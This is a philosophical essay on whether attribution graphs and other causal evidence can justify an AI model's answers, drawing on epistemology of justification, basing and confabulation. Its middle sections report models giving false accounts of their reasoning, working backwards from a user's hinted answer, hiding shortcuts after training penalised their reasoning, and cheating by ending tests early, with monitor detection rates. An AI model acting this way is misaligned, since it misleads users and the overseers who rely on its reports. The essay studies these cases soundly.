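The Australian philosopher Huw Price distinguishes two kinds of naturalist. An *object naturalist* asks what thing in the world the word "reason" refers to, and has trouble finding it among neurons and particles. A *subject naturalist* studies the people who use the word and asks what it does for them. The word "hello," for example, doesn't refer to anything, but that doesn't make greetings supernatural, and a naturalist can account for them by explaining why people greet one another.

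Price has offered an explanation of this kind for "true". If people voiced their opinions but never treated anyone who disagreed as mistaken, Dr Patel might say "preeclampsia" and Dr Grant "gallstones", and they would have no more to argue about than two diners who order different soups. Treating a disagreement as a sign that someone is wrong gives people a motive to resolve it, and so to pool what they know. An account of "reason" might build on this, since people who want to resolve a disagreement need a way to say which considerations should count.

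Knowles (2026) explains that Price extends this approach to every kind of talk, under the name *global expressivism*, because he rejects representation as a theoretical notion. Price therefore deflates questions about what norms are made of instead of trying to answer them. He also deflates the idea that the function of words in general is to stand for things.

The global version removes the suspicion that talk of reasons is inferior to science because only science describes reality. But it also means Price can no longer distinguish the two by saying that only the graph's claims represent the world. He can still distinguish them by their function, since a claim about a feature's activity has to track measurements, while a claim about what justifies a diagnosis guides what people go on to believe. That is enough for premise 3, which requires two kinds of statement but not two kinds of reality.

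### How close this comes to Sellars and Brandom

Gibbard borrows Sellars's phrase "fraught with ought" for normative concepts. His pairs join norms to facts in much the same way that Sellars wanted to join the language of intentions to the scientific picture of the world. But for Sellars the intentions that matter belong to a community, whereas Gibbard's planner can work alone. She judges what Patel ought to believe by planning what to believe for the imaginary case of being Patel.

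Brandom also explains "justified" by what people do when they use the word. He calls himself an expressivist too, though not in the usual ethical sense, as Gaitán-Torres (2013) notes in *Normativity for Social Sciences*. But he treats entitlement as a standing within a social practice, and he describes the practice itself as correct or incorrect. Gibbard hopes to explain in naturalistic terms what it is to believe that something is warranted, which includes a strong tendency to act accordingly.

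By 2009 this difference had narrowed. Gibbard accepts that his claim about the meaning of "ought" is a claim about how to use the word, and so is normative. He asks whether this makes his theory viciously circular, and ends by saying that a non-naturalist could accept the position. He and Brandom still differ mainly over whether a psychologist could describe what it is to accept a norm without relying on norms.

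### Quine: settling for psychology

The American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed replacing the theory of justification altogether. *Epistemology Naturalized* (Quine 1969) begins with the failure of an old project to base science on sense experience by defining physical terms in terms of experience and deducing physical truths from it. The deductions were hopeless because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. The definitions failed because a statement about physical objects usually has observable consequences only as part of a larger theory.

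Since people ultimately have only the stimulation of their senses to go on, Quine asks, "Why not settle for psychology?" Psychologists could use the rest of science to study how a human being receives patterns of light and eventually produces a description of the world and its history. Relying on science would be circular if the aim were to prove science from scratch, but Quine has given up that aim.

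Quine's replacement would extend even to the old dispute about which experiences come first in the order of justification. He suggests that one thing is prior to another if it is causally nearer to the sense organs. An attribution graph could provide a similar test for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the blood-pressure features would count as prior to the preeclampsia features because they come between those features and the prompt.

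Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology?"*, objects that Quine has changed the subject. Species process information differently, so how an input leads to a belief varies between them, but how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis does not. Likewise, two language models may have different circuits, but a blood pressure reading of 162/98 is equally good evidence of preeclampsia whichever model receives it. Kim adds that Quine's argument refutes only the demand for certainty, and philosophers can drop that demand and still ask which beliefs are justified. If they give up that question too, Kim wonders why they should turn to psychology rather than an unrelated science such as ornithology.

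Kim also uses Davidson's point that saying what someone believes requires making rational sense of her, so Quine's psychologist has to evaluate beliefs in order to study them. Studying her neural states instead wouldn't avoid this. If the psychologist picks out the relevant states by matching them to beliefs, he still has to interpret her, and if he ignores beliefs, he is no longer studying knowledge. This is a strong argument that psychologists must use standards of rationality, but it doesn't show that these standards are a further kind of fact.

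Kim is less opposed to naturalism than this may suggest. He wants a theory of justification to state its criteria in purely descriptive terms, as Goldman's does. He places reliabilists closer to Descartes than to Quine, because they are still trying to say when a belief is justified.

Hookway explains in *Naturalism and Rationality* that Quine answers the complaint about norms by treating them as instrumental. "Ask about her vision" is good advice if asking is an effective way to detect severe preeclampsia, which is a factual matter. This answers much of the complaint for a doctor who already wants the right diagnosis. But the doctor usually has to judge from evidence whether a method is effective, and "This trial is good evidence" is another claim about what supports a conclusion.

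### Turner: belief in norms is enough

Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, takes debunking further in *Explaining the Normative* (2010). According to a review in Times Higher Education, Turner examines Sellars, McDowell and Brandom and concludes that projects like theirs fail because they look for something that doesn't exist.

Turner's own summary, *The Argument of Explaining the Normative*, starts with the law. To explain what judges and police officers do, we need to know that they *believe* the law is binding. Whether it is binding makes no difference to the explanation. Turner compares this with the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's account of gifts among the Maori, who believed that a force called *hau* attaches to a gift until the recipient gives something in return. Even a normativist would explain the exchange by people's belief in *hau*, not by *hau* itself. Turner asks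 why the binding force of law, or of reasons, should be any different. He calls such beliefs "Good Bad Theories", meaning they are good for coordinating people but bad as explanations.

Turner also doubts that people must share a set of rules to understand one another. *Interrogating the normative* (Carrigan, 2013) quotes his alternative, in which people project meanings onto one another by empathy and correct these projections as they interact. For example, two nurses may have learned to use "severe headache" in different hospitals. Each guesses what the other means, and they revise their guesses when a patient's notes don't make sense. They can work together well without having grasped the same rule.

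Sellars had already used Jones's debt to show that beliefs about norms can explain what people do, so a normativist can accept much of what Turner says about explanation and still reject his conclusion. The comparison with *hau* is weaker than it looks, because *hau* was supposed to be a force that affects people. If belief in *hau* accounts for everything that happens, we have no reason to posit the force. But "High blood pressure is a reason to suspect preeclampsia" isn't a hypothesis about what makes doctors suspect it. As Gaitán-Torres points out, Turner seems to assume that normative talk is meant to represent an external reality. This brings him close to an *error theory*, on which people who make normative claims are trying to state facts of a special kind and always fail because there are none.

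Some normativists deserve Turner's criticism. In a later paper, *The Naturalistic Moment in Normativism*, he complains that they make factual claims about real processes and then insist that social science can't explain those processes. If someone says that judges couldn't apply the law unless it really bound them, Turner is right to ask for evidence, and the judges' beliefs and habits seem enough to explain how they apply it.

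Still, debunking doesn't show that a mechanism can justify a decision, because if nothing is ever justified, a graph can't justify a diagnosis either. A doctor who asks whether she should trust the model's answer would learn only why people tend to trust such answers.

She sometimes needs that kind of history. Ratcliffe (2025), in *Out of the Fly-Bottle*, discusses "genealogical anxiety", the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's term for the fear that learning what caused our ideas will discredit them. Ratcliffe thinks that a belief's history clearly does undermine it in some cases. The model with corrupted records is one such case, because its training tied its answers to faulty labels. But all beliefs have causes, so a doctor who wants to know which of her beliefs are undermined has to distinguish good histories from bad ones, and a debunker who rejects all talk of justification can't help her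 do that.

### Can a debunker argue?

Normativists often say that debunkers refute themselves. Turner expects readers to accept his conclusion because his arguments support it, but they have no reason to do so if nothing ever really supports anything. In *The Epistemology of "Epistemology Naturalized"*, Roth reports a related charge from Hilary Putnam and Bas van Fraassen, who say that Quine's naturalism can't legitimate its own presuppositions.

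Turner answers that he uses words such as "rational" in a non-normative way, and that learning, habit and empathy can explain how people follow an argument. He cites mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. Such cells might help someone recognise that another person is reaching for a cup, but seeing that a proof is invalid takes much more, and Turner says little about what else is involved.

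Turner's *hau* example suggests a better defence. An anthropologist living among the Maori whom Mauss described could return every gift without believing in *hau*. In the same way, a debunker can answer objections and withdraw false claims without believing that the standards of argument are facts of a special kind. A normativist may reply that the anthropologist can go home, whereas nobody can stop reasoning. Turner agrees that rationality is a harder case than *hau*. But the fact that people can't give up a practice doesn't show that special facts lie behind it.

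So arguing presupposes the practice of arguing, which includes *saying* that one thing is a reason for another. If Turner thinks that all claims about reasons are false, he can't sincerely say that the *hau* example is a reason to doubt norms, just as the anthropologist couldn't sincerely tell a visitor that *hau* obliged him to return a necklace. Turner's theory could still be true, and his book could still cause people to believe it, so this isn't a contradiction. But he couldn't say that they would be justified in believing it, which is awkward for someone offering an argument.

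An expressivist doesn't have this problem. For her, to call the *hau* example a reason to doubt norms is to endorse giving it weight, and Turner presumably does endorse that. Gaitán-Torres recommends expressivism to Turner because it lets us keep ordinary normative talk without adding special facts to the world. He quotes Turner asking, "Can we have normative talk without normativity?" If Turner took this advice, he could say that his arguments support his conclusion. But he would then have to accept that calling the preeclampsia diagnosis justified goes beyond any account of its causes, which is premise 3.

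## Whether a stated reason was the reason acted on

Someone who accepts premise 3 can still find causal evidence useful. Even if describing a decision's causes is not the same as saying that good reasons support it, the description might show whether the decision was made *for* those reasons. Normativists and naturalists disagree about how relevant that would be to justification.

Suppose two jurors hear that a man's fingerprints were on a burgled safe, and both vote to convict him. The first is persuaded by the fingerprints, but the second hardly listens and votes to convict because the man has a tattoo on his neck. Both jurors have what is usually called *propositional justification*, which means having good reasons for a belief. Only the first juror also has *doxastic justification*, which means holding the belief on the basis of those reasons (McCain, 2012).

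The *basing relation* links the first juror's belief to the fingerprints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. According to the entry, philosophers generally think a justified belief has to be based on a reason, though this isn't enough, since the reason may be bad. So a normativist who thinks causes are irrelevant to justification in *every* sense has to deny either that basing matters to justification or that it has anything to do with causes.

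### Theories of basing

The simplest theory is that a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it, much as Davidson thought a wish explains an action by causing it. *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* calls the idea that basing involves causes intuitive and widely accepted, because giving a belief's basis explains why someone holds it. But not every cause is a basis. *Epistemic Reasons II* gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs without being her reason for holding them.

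A good reason can also cause a belief in the wrong way. Suppose a patient's high blood pressure reading startles a trainee doctor into dropping his phone, which lights up and shows an appeal from a preeclampsia charity. He is superstitious, takes this as a sign, and concludes that the patient has preeclampsia. The reading caused his belief and is a good reason for it, but he doesn't believe it for that reason. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes such *deviant causal chains* as the basis of the most common objection to causal theories.

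*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists three alternatives. On the *doxastic* theory, whether a belief is based on a reason depends on whether the reason seems good to the believer. On the *dispositional* theory, it depends roughly on whether she would revise or give up the belief if she lost the reason. On the third kind of theory, it depends on what she would say if asked to defend the belief.

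Two of these theories have trouble with the second juror. He would probably agree that fingerprints are good evidence, and he would certainly mention them rather than the tattoo to the foreman. The dispositional theory does better, because he would still vote to convict if the fingerprints turned out to be someone else's.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer thought a belief could be justified by reasons that play no part in causing it. He imagined a lawyer who believes his client is innocent because of a tarot reading. The reading prompts him to look at the evidence again, and he finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence. His feelings about the crime are so strong that the argument wouldn't convince him if he didn't trust the cards. Lehrer held that the lawyer still *knows* his client is innocent. Many philosophers disagree, and the lawyer seems to have a good argument that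 he isn't relying on.

McCain defends a causal theory that uses an *interventionist* account of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving alone whatever else affects the second, would change the second. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* reports that McCain thinks his version avoids the problems raised by deviant chains and by cases in which two reasons are each enough to produce the belief. An interventionist theory suits attribution graphs, since researchers already test them by intervening on features. But the theory needs some restriction on the route from reason to belief, because the trainee's phone would have stayed in his hand if the reading had been normal.

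*A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* supplies one. A reason has to cause the belief, and it has to do so because the believer *takes* it to support the belief, meaning that she believes it is evidence for the belief. This excludes the lesion and the dropped phone, but it may exclude too much. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes a bar that shows its customers subliminal messages saying it sells hot pretzels. A customer who responds reliably to such messages might plausibly know that the bar sells pretzels, and if she does, her belief must be based on the messages. But she has never noticed them, so she can't take them to support anything.

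Graff argues that operative reasons require a normative attitude, which is close to this "taking" condition. A graph that runs from a symptom to a diagnosis shows only part of what basing involves if the condition is right, but may show nearly all of what basing involves if it is wrong.

### Carrying the one

A model's account of its reasons can be a good justification and still be false about what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When the researchers traced the answer again in this longer exchange, they found the same two paths as before, one for the rough size of the sum (near 92) and one for its last digit.

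Either method supports 95, since 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model used one justification and wrote down the other. Its account was partly right, because it had combined the 6 and the 9, using something like a memorised table, but it was false about how the model had dealt with the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns. It learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the method taught in schools, but the method it actually uses develops as training adjusts its weights and can be one that nobody teaches.

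### Working back from a hint

In a harder test, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4, but the true value is about 0.755. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. So the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to a step that would lead to it.

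Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the original model. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved its response away from 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, the model's working consistently ended at the new answer. For comparison, they gave it a problem that required the square root of 64. It always computed 8 and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though its working sometimes wavered.

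The user's claim was some reason to believe the answer, just as hearing that a friend has done a calculation carefully is some reason to believe the result. But a user who wants to check his own work gains nothing from a model that accepts his answer and presents it as a fresh calculation. The working also misleads other readers, because it appears to add support to the answer.

The researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they already suspected what they would find. Their graph also doesn't show why the model attended to the user's answer.

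Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a broader experiment that didn't use circuits. Researchers put hints in questions and checked whether the model mentioned using them in its written reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). Comparing a model's answers with and without a hint is a causal experiment, though it intervenes on the prompt rather than the network.

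### When training changes the account

Stated reasons are outputs too, and training can change them separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any model Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details.

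The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Words connected with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. But signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

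This counts against the theory that the basis of a belief or decision is whatever someone would say in its defence. On that theory, the penalty would have changed the basis of the model's solutions by changing what the model wrote about them, even though the solutions relied on shortcuts more than ever.

Stated reasons still have some value as evidence. Naru News also describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that cheated by ending software tests early. A monitor given only the model's actions detected 60% of the cheating, and one also given its reasoning detected 95%.

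### Tracing written reasoning

A rationale written after an answer, like the story about carrying the 1, can't have produced that answer. Reasoning written before an answer might have, because the model reads its own text as it continues. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two properties of such text. It is *sufficient* if it contains enough information to determine the answer, and *necessary* if the model uses it instead of going straight from the question to the answer. This is very close to the difference between having a good reason and basing a belief on it. The second juror could write an excellent summary of the fingerprint evidence that was sufficient for his verdict but not necessary.

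Experiments inside networks suggest that a model can rely on its written reasoning to a greater or lesser degree. Chen, Plaat and van Stein took features from runs in which a model reasoned in writing about mathematics problems and inserted them into runs in which it didn't. This made the answers significantly more probable in a model with 2.8 billion weights but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) used interventions to measure how closely the written reasoning was tied to the answer at each layer. Larger models of the same family generally showed a stronger connection, but its strength varied considerably between layers. The study raises the question of which layer researchers should report, and there may be no single correct choice. If so, "partly" will sometimes be the best answer to whether a stated reason was the model's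 reason.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how a model's internal states and its written text develop. The two developed more similarly when the reasoning was faithful, particularly towards the end. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* makes a similar comparison using attribution graphs.

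*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studied models that answer questions using documents they have looked up. Correct answers tended to come from deep, well-integrated graphs, and unfaithful ones from fragmented graphs. The study therefore trained a second network to predict from a graph's structure whether an answer was faithful. The link between structure and faithfulness is perhaps the most interesting result for a naturalist, because such a detector might recognise poor basing without anyone reading the labels on the features. But the detector learned from examples that somebody had already judged faithful or unfaithful.

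### How well people know their own reasons

People misreport what moved them too. *Stranger than Fiction* describes an experiment in which shoppers chose between four pairs of nylon stockings and then explained their choice. The pairs were identical, and the shoppers strongly favoured the one furthest to the right, but nobody mentioned its position. They *confabulated*, meaning they answered a question about themselves without knowing the answer and without intending to deceive anyone.

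*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues from this and many other experiments that people explain themselves by applying general theories about what causes what, and that even an accurate report is accurate only because the theory happens to fit. In one of the other experiments, volunteers who had received painful electric shocks agreed to go through them again. The experimenters gave some of them a good reason and told others that they were merely curious. The second group reacted less to the shocks physically and learned better, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks were mild, but they didn't report significantly less pain. Claude 3.5 Haiku's story about carrying the 1 also looks like a plausible theory, in this case of how addition works, applied where it doesn't fit.

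Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found something similar when they asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive. They sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons, and many participants defended a choice they hadn't made. Their 2006 paper, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared these explanations with ones for real choices and found very few differences. It also noted that Nisbett and Wilson's paper was perhaps the most cited in its field, yet no research programme continued its work.

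*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about the stockings are wrong about what introspection is supposed to detect. One could develop this objection by separating operative reasons from other causes. A shopper who says she chose a pair because it was sheerer may be telling the truth about her reason, even if its position made it look sheerer. Position would then be a cause of her choice but not one of her reasons, like the hunger of the walker in the hills. This defence doesn't work for the cosine, because the model presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation, and the graph indicates that it got 0.8 from the user's answer.

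*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best modern evidence against Nisbett and Wilson. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, which varied in nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights from their choices. For the average participant, the reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. Only 40% of participants weighed all the attributes, and the rest took mental shortcuts. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone weighs them all, so their method probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

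Accurate reports don't prove that people can observe their own thinking. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that people may have inferred them from their own behaviour. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to guess the weights accurately. These observers did worse than the participants, which suggests that the participants knew something their choices didn't reveal. Researchers could similarly test whether a language model predicts its own dependence on a symptom better than a second model that has seen all the first model's answers.

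Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Their reports of which shortcuts they had used were better than chance but only weakly related to the shortcuts the researchers detected. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku was right that it had combined the 6 and the 9 but wrong about the method. For justification, knowing which factors affected a decision usually matters more than knowing how they were combined. A doctor can diagnose preeclampsia because of a patient's blood pressure without knowing how her own brain weighed the reading against the other symptoms.

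### Two models, one diagnosis

Suppose two new models read the notes of the woman in the preeclampsia prompt. Both suggest preeclampsia, and both write that her blood pressure, abdominal pain and liver results point to it. In the first model, the graph runs from these findings to the diagnosis, and suppressing the features for them changes the answer. In the second, it runs from her pregnancy alone. Nearly every question about a pregnant woman in that model's training had "preeclampsia" as its answer, so the model gives this answer and then lists whatever findings a textbook would mention. (Real models may fall somewhere between the two, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose graph gave most weight to the pregnancy.)

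The propositional justification is the same in both cases, because the woman's symptoms support the diagnosis whichever model reads them. Only the first model's answer is based on those symptoms, if a model's answers can be based on reasons at all. An obstetrician who checks the written reasons against the notes may not care about this difference. If the blood pressure convinces her, she bases her own belief on it, and either model has only given her a useful suggestion.

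The difference matters if she relies on a model without checking. If the next patient is 30 weeks pregnant and has gallstones and normal blood pressure, the second model will still suggest preeclampsia, probably with another convincing list of reasons.

A normativist can accept all this and say that the graph is evidence of what the model based its diagnosis on, not a reason for the diagnosis. Suppose a hidden camera had recorded the first juror changing her mind over the fingerprints. The recording would be good evidence that she based her verdict on them, but nobody could use it to prove that the man burgled the safe. Likewise, the obstetrician should mention the blood pressure if a colleague asks why it is right to suspect preeclampsia, and show him the graph if he asks whether the model relied on the blood pressure.

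A graph can sometimes be a reason for a diagnosis, however, though only indirectly, through what it shows about the patient. For example, an obstetrician who had lost the notes could use the first model's graph as a measuring instrument and learn that the patient's blood pressure was probably high, which would be a reason to suspect preeclampsia.

A naturalist will say that this concedes most of what she wanted. Researchers wanted to know whether a model had reached its answer in a way that deserved trust, and few thought that a graph could replace medicine. The normativist now agrees that whether a model's answer was reached in a trustworthy way depends partly on causes. If doxastic justification consists of a good reason plus basing, and basing is a causal relation, then science can establish the basing, and doctors routinely establish that the reason is good. She can add that the second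 model's stated reasons were flawless, so examining those reasons alone would not have exposed the problem.

The naturalist is right that the claim of irrelevance is false. If the models differ only in what caused their answers, and one answer is better founded than the other, then causes matter to whether an answer is well founded. But this doesn't refute premise 3, because the model trained on corrupted records might base "gallstones" on exactly the same symptoms, and its graph might be just as clear.

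### What could decide it

Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Changing the blood pressure in the prompt to normal would expose the second model fairly quickly, because its answer would stay the same. Circuit evidence is more useful when nobody knows which changes to try, or when a model has two routes to the same answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had from Dallas to Austin. Researchers could estimate how much each route contributes by suppressing one at a time, though this can mislead if the other route compensates.

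Researchers could also try to test whether a model *takes* a symptom to be evidence or merely responds to it, though this is harder. They might add to the notes that the blood-pressure monitor was faulty. A model that treats the reading as evidence should then give it less weight, and the graph should contain features for the fault that weaken the path from blood pressure to preeclampsia. Suppressing those features should remove the effect. The effect should also extend to other instruments and diseases, and the model's written reasons should change to match. A model that merely associates blood pressure with preeclampsia would be more likely to give the reading the same weight as before.

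If a model failed such tests, naturalists would have to accept that its answers aren't based on reasons in the demanding sense. If it passed, a normativist could no longer say that the graph showed only one thing triggering another, as the high reading triggered the trainee's superstition. She might reply that even very flexible responses don't amount to taking something to be a reason. But no further experiment on the circuit could support that reply, so she would have to point to something outside the circuit, such as whether anyone can hold the model to what it says.

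## Whether a justification needs someone who can answer for it

When Dr Grant objected that pain can raise blood pressure, Dr Patel told him about the midwife's second reading. An attribution graph can't respond to objections like this. It shows how strongly the blood-pressure features influenced the diagnosis, but if Grant doubts that the reading means much, looking at the graph again won't help him. For someone who thinks justifying is something people do for one another, this is enough to disqualify the graph as a justification.

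The objection is sound but limited. Doctors often cite textbooks, which can't answer questions either. The objection also applies only to the *activity* of justifying. The patient's blood pressure would support the diagnosis even if nobody were available to defend it, just as the missing footbridge supported turning back. The remaining dispute is about who can defend a model's diagnosis: the model, a person or nobody.

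### Tools that seem to make claims

Some philosophers who follow Sellars and Brandom regard AI systems as sophisticated tools. A bookseller who recommends a novel owes the customer an answer if she asks why, but on this view a website that recommends it doesn't, because it can't undertake a commitment. These philosophers admit that the website seems to claim that she will like the novel, and that she may rely on that claim when she buys a second copy for a friend with similar tastes. But they compare the recommendation to a thermometer reading, which a doctor can use as evidence for a claim of her own. They allow that machines may one day undertake commitments, though they don't know what would show that this had happened.

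They also worry that AI systems are too complex to be good tools. They argue that if a doctor can't check an output, she can't take responsibility for it and perhaps shouldn't treat it as evidence at all. That seems too strict, because she can learn from a good trial how often to expect mistakes, even if she can't follow the computation behind any particular answer.

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that complexity doesn't prevent a system from being a rational agent. Human beings are good evidence for this, since Patel's colleagues can argue with her without knowing what her neurons are doing. Marchettoni also holds that any AI system able to play Brandom's game belongs in the space of reasons, which leaves open whether any present system can play it.

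Marchettoni thinks this approach reopens the debate about transparency, and it might. Hospitals don't ask doctors for brain scans, because they can ask them for reasons. If they could ask a model for its reasons in the same sense, they would need a separate argument for inspecting its circuits. One such argument is that a model can misreport how it reached an answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had carried the 1.

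### Vouching for a machine

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's output can't justify anything unless a person answers for it. They start from the *responsibility gap*. When a machine does harm, it can't be blamed, and perhaps none of the people involved had enough control over it to deserve blame either. Sparrow and Flenady think the same problem arises when a machine tells people something. On Brandom's view, asserting something is an action for which the speaker is responsible. If machines can't be responsible for what they do, they can't assert anything, so their outputs aren't testimony.

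Their military example shows how close the two gaps are. Many people object to weapons that select whom to kill without a human decision. Sparrow and Flenady point out that it would be no better if a machine only listed targets and soldiers routinely attacked everyone on the list.

They think this *testimony gap* usually goes unnoticed because somebody has already vouched for the machine. A doctor who trusts a blood-pressure monitor is really trusting its manufacturer, a regulator or a colleague. If someone disputes the reading, the person who vouched for the monitor has to give reasons for relying on it. Answering "The machine said so" would be what McDowell calls an exculpation, like the driver's explanation that a lorry pushed her over the line.

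Sparrow and Flenady say that to be entitled to vouch for a machine, a person needs not only technical knowledge but also the right social standing, such as membership of a profession or a record of sound judgment. They compare the standards for vouching to the common law, in which later judges can decide that an earlier ruling was a mistake. A hospital that lets its doctors rely on a model today may likewise conclude in five years that this was reckless. Experts may also be competent to vouch for only part of what matters. An expert who shows that a crime-prediction system is accurate hasn't shown that the police should use it to justify arrests in a community they have long treated unfairly.

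Sometimes a person has to answer for a machine's decision without being able to defend it. Suppose a hospital requires an obstetrician to sign every diagnosis a model suggests, but gives her only ten seconds for each. Sparrow and Flenady warn that holding people responsible in this way may be unjust.

"The Space of Reasons and the Realm of Law" goes too far in saying that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for them. Narrow rings in a tree's trunk can be evidence of a drought, though nobody vouches for the tree. The paper itself reports Brandom's view that a listener can infer from a reliable parrot's squawk that something red is nearby. Whoever draws such an inference has to answer for it, but the rings and the squawk were evidence before anyone drew it.

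Some outputs don't depend on anyone's word. If a model flags that a blood pressure reading of 162/98 at 30 weeks suggests preeclampsia, an obstetrician can check the reading in the notes and the medical claim in a textbook. Similarly, a valid proof is just as good when its source is unknown. The testimony gap matters when she relies on the model instead of checking.

### From remorse to reasons

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't give reasons because they can't be responsible. Their explanation is that responsibility makes sense only for beings that could conceivably feel remorse and suffer punishment. People judge from faces and voices whether a wrongdoer is truly sorry or just annoyed about the consequences. Sparrow and Flenady say that nobody could tell the difference with something that looks like a filing cabinet, so there would be no difference to talk about. But they add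 that readers can reject this explanation as long as they agree that machines aren't moral agents.

Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way people learn language. Using a language means following rules, and people learn to follow rules because others correct and sometimes punish them. So a machine could count as a language user only if we could hold it to account. Sambrotta thinks we can't yet, because machines don't appreciate punishment or reward.

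But the purpose that Sambrotta gives for sanctions is to help the learner improve, and engineers can improve a model without causing it any pain. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, suggest that negative feedback in training already works as a sanction in Brandom's sense. In the method they describe, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Its error on one comparison is

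$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

where each $r$ is a score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the two answers get the same score, the error is about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the error falls to about 0.13. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

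The formula depends only on which answer people preferred. If they had preferred "gallstones" for patients with preeclampsia, training would have rewarded that answer just as much. Arai and Tsugawa accept something close to this, because they think truth for such a model is a matter of consensus between it and the people it interacts with. But Brandom thinks a whole profession can be wrong, as doctors were about bleeding women with eclampsia. So even if ratings are sanctions, they don't settle which answers are right.

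Brandom's example of the hut suggests that a sanction needn't hurt, since a punishment there can be the loss of the right to attend a festival. In ordinary conversation, the usual penalty for making bad claims is that other people stop trusting what the speaker says, and they can stop trusting a model's output too.

Sparrow and Flenady could reply that a nurse who throws away a faulty thermometer hasn't penalised it. This is a good reply, but throwing away a thermometer differs from losing trust in a doctor because the doctor can dispute her colleagues' verdict, explain what went wrong and change what she says until they trust her again. A machine might have these abilities without being able to suffer. A doctor who had never felt remorse could still defend a diagnosis brilliantly. Sparrow and Flenady would say that we can at least imagine her feeling it, but that seems to add nothing to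 her defence.

Sparrow and Flenady's better argument, which doesn't mention remorse, is that part of understanding a claim is knowing what to do about it. Brandom's toddler lacked this knowledge when he said that the house was on fire. Sparrow and Flenady observe that ChatGPT can report that a red thing isn't green but can't stop at a red light. This is a fair criticism of a system that only writes text. But a driverless car can stop at a red light, and a model connected to a hospital's ordering system could request the urine test that its diagnosis calls for.

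Sparrow and Flenady would answer that such a machine still isn't responsible if it fails to act. That may be true, and it is a good reason to make sure an injured patient can complain to a person. But it doesn't follow that the machine can't give reasons, unless answering for a claim requires the kind of responsibility that goes with blame. They assume it does because Brandom treats assertions as actions. But his account of the game requires only that a speaker back up a claim or lose entitlement to it.

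### Answering and retracting

Sambrotta (2026), a sceptic, accepts in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* that chatbots already offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted. Sambrotta calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody undertakes the commitment. Sambrotta argues that models respond to statistical norms about which words occur together, whereas speakers respond to norms about what follows from what.

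This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone could equally say that Patel's brain responds to electrical signals and not to evidence. Davidson pointed out that one event can have two descriptions, so Sambrotta needs a separate argument that a model which responds to word patterns doesn't also respond to evidence. Sambrotta also rejects a compromise on which chatbots make "proto-assertions", much as children do early in learning to talk. The compromise has some appeal, because a system might answer challenges well and still be poor at standing by its answers.

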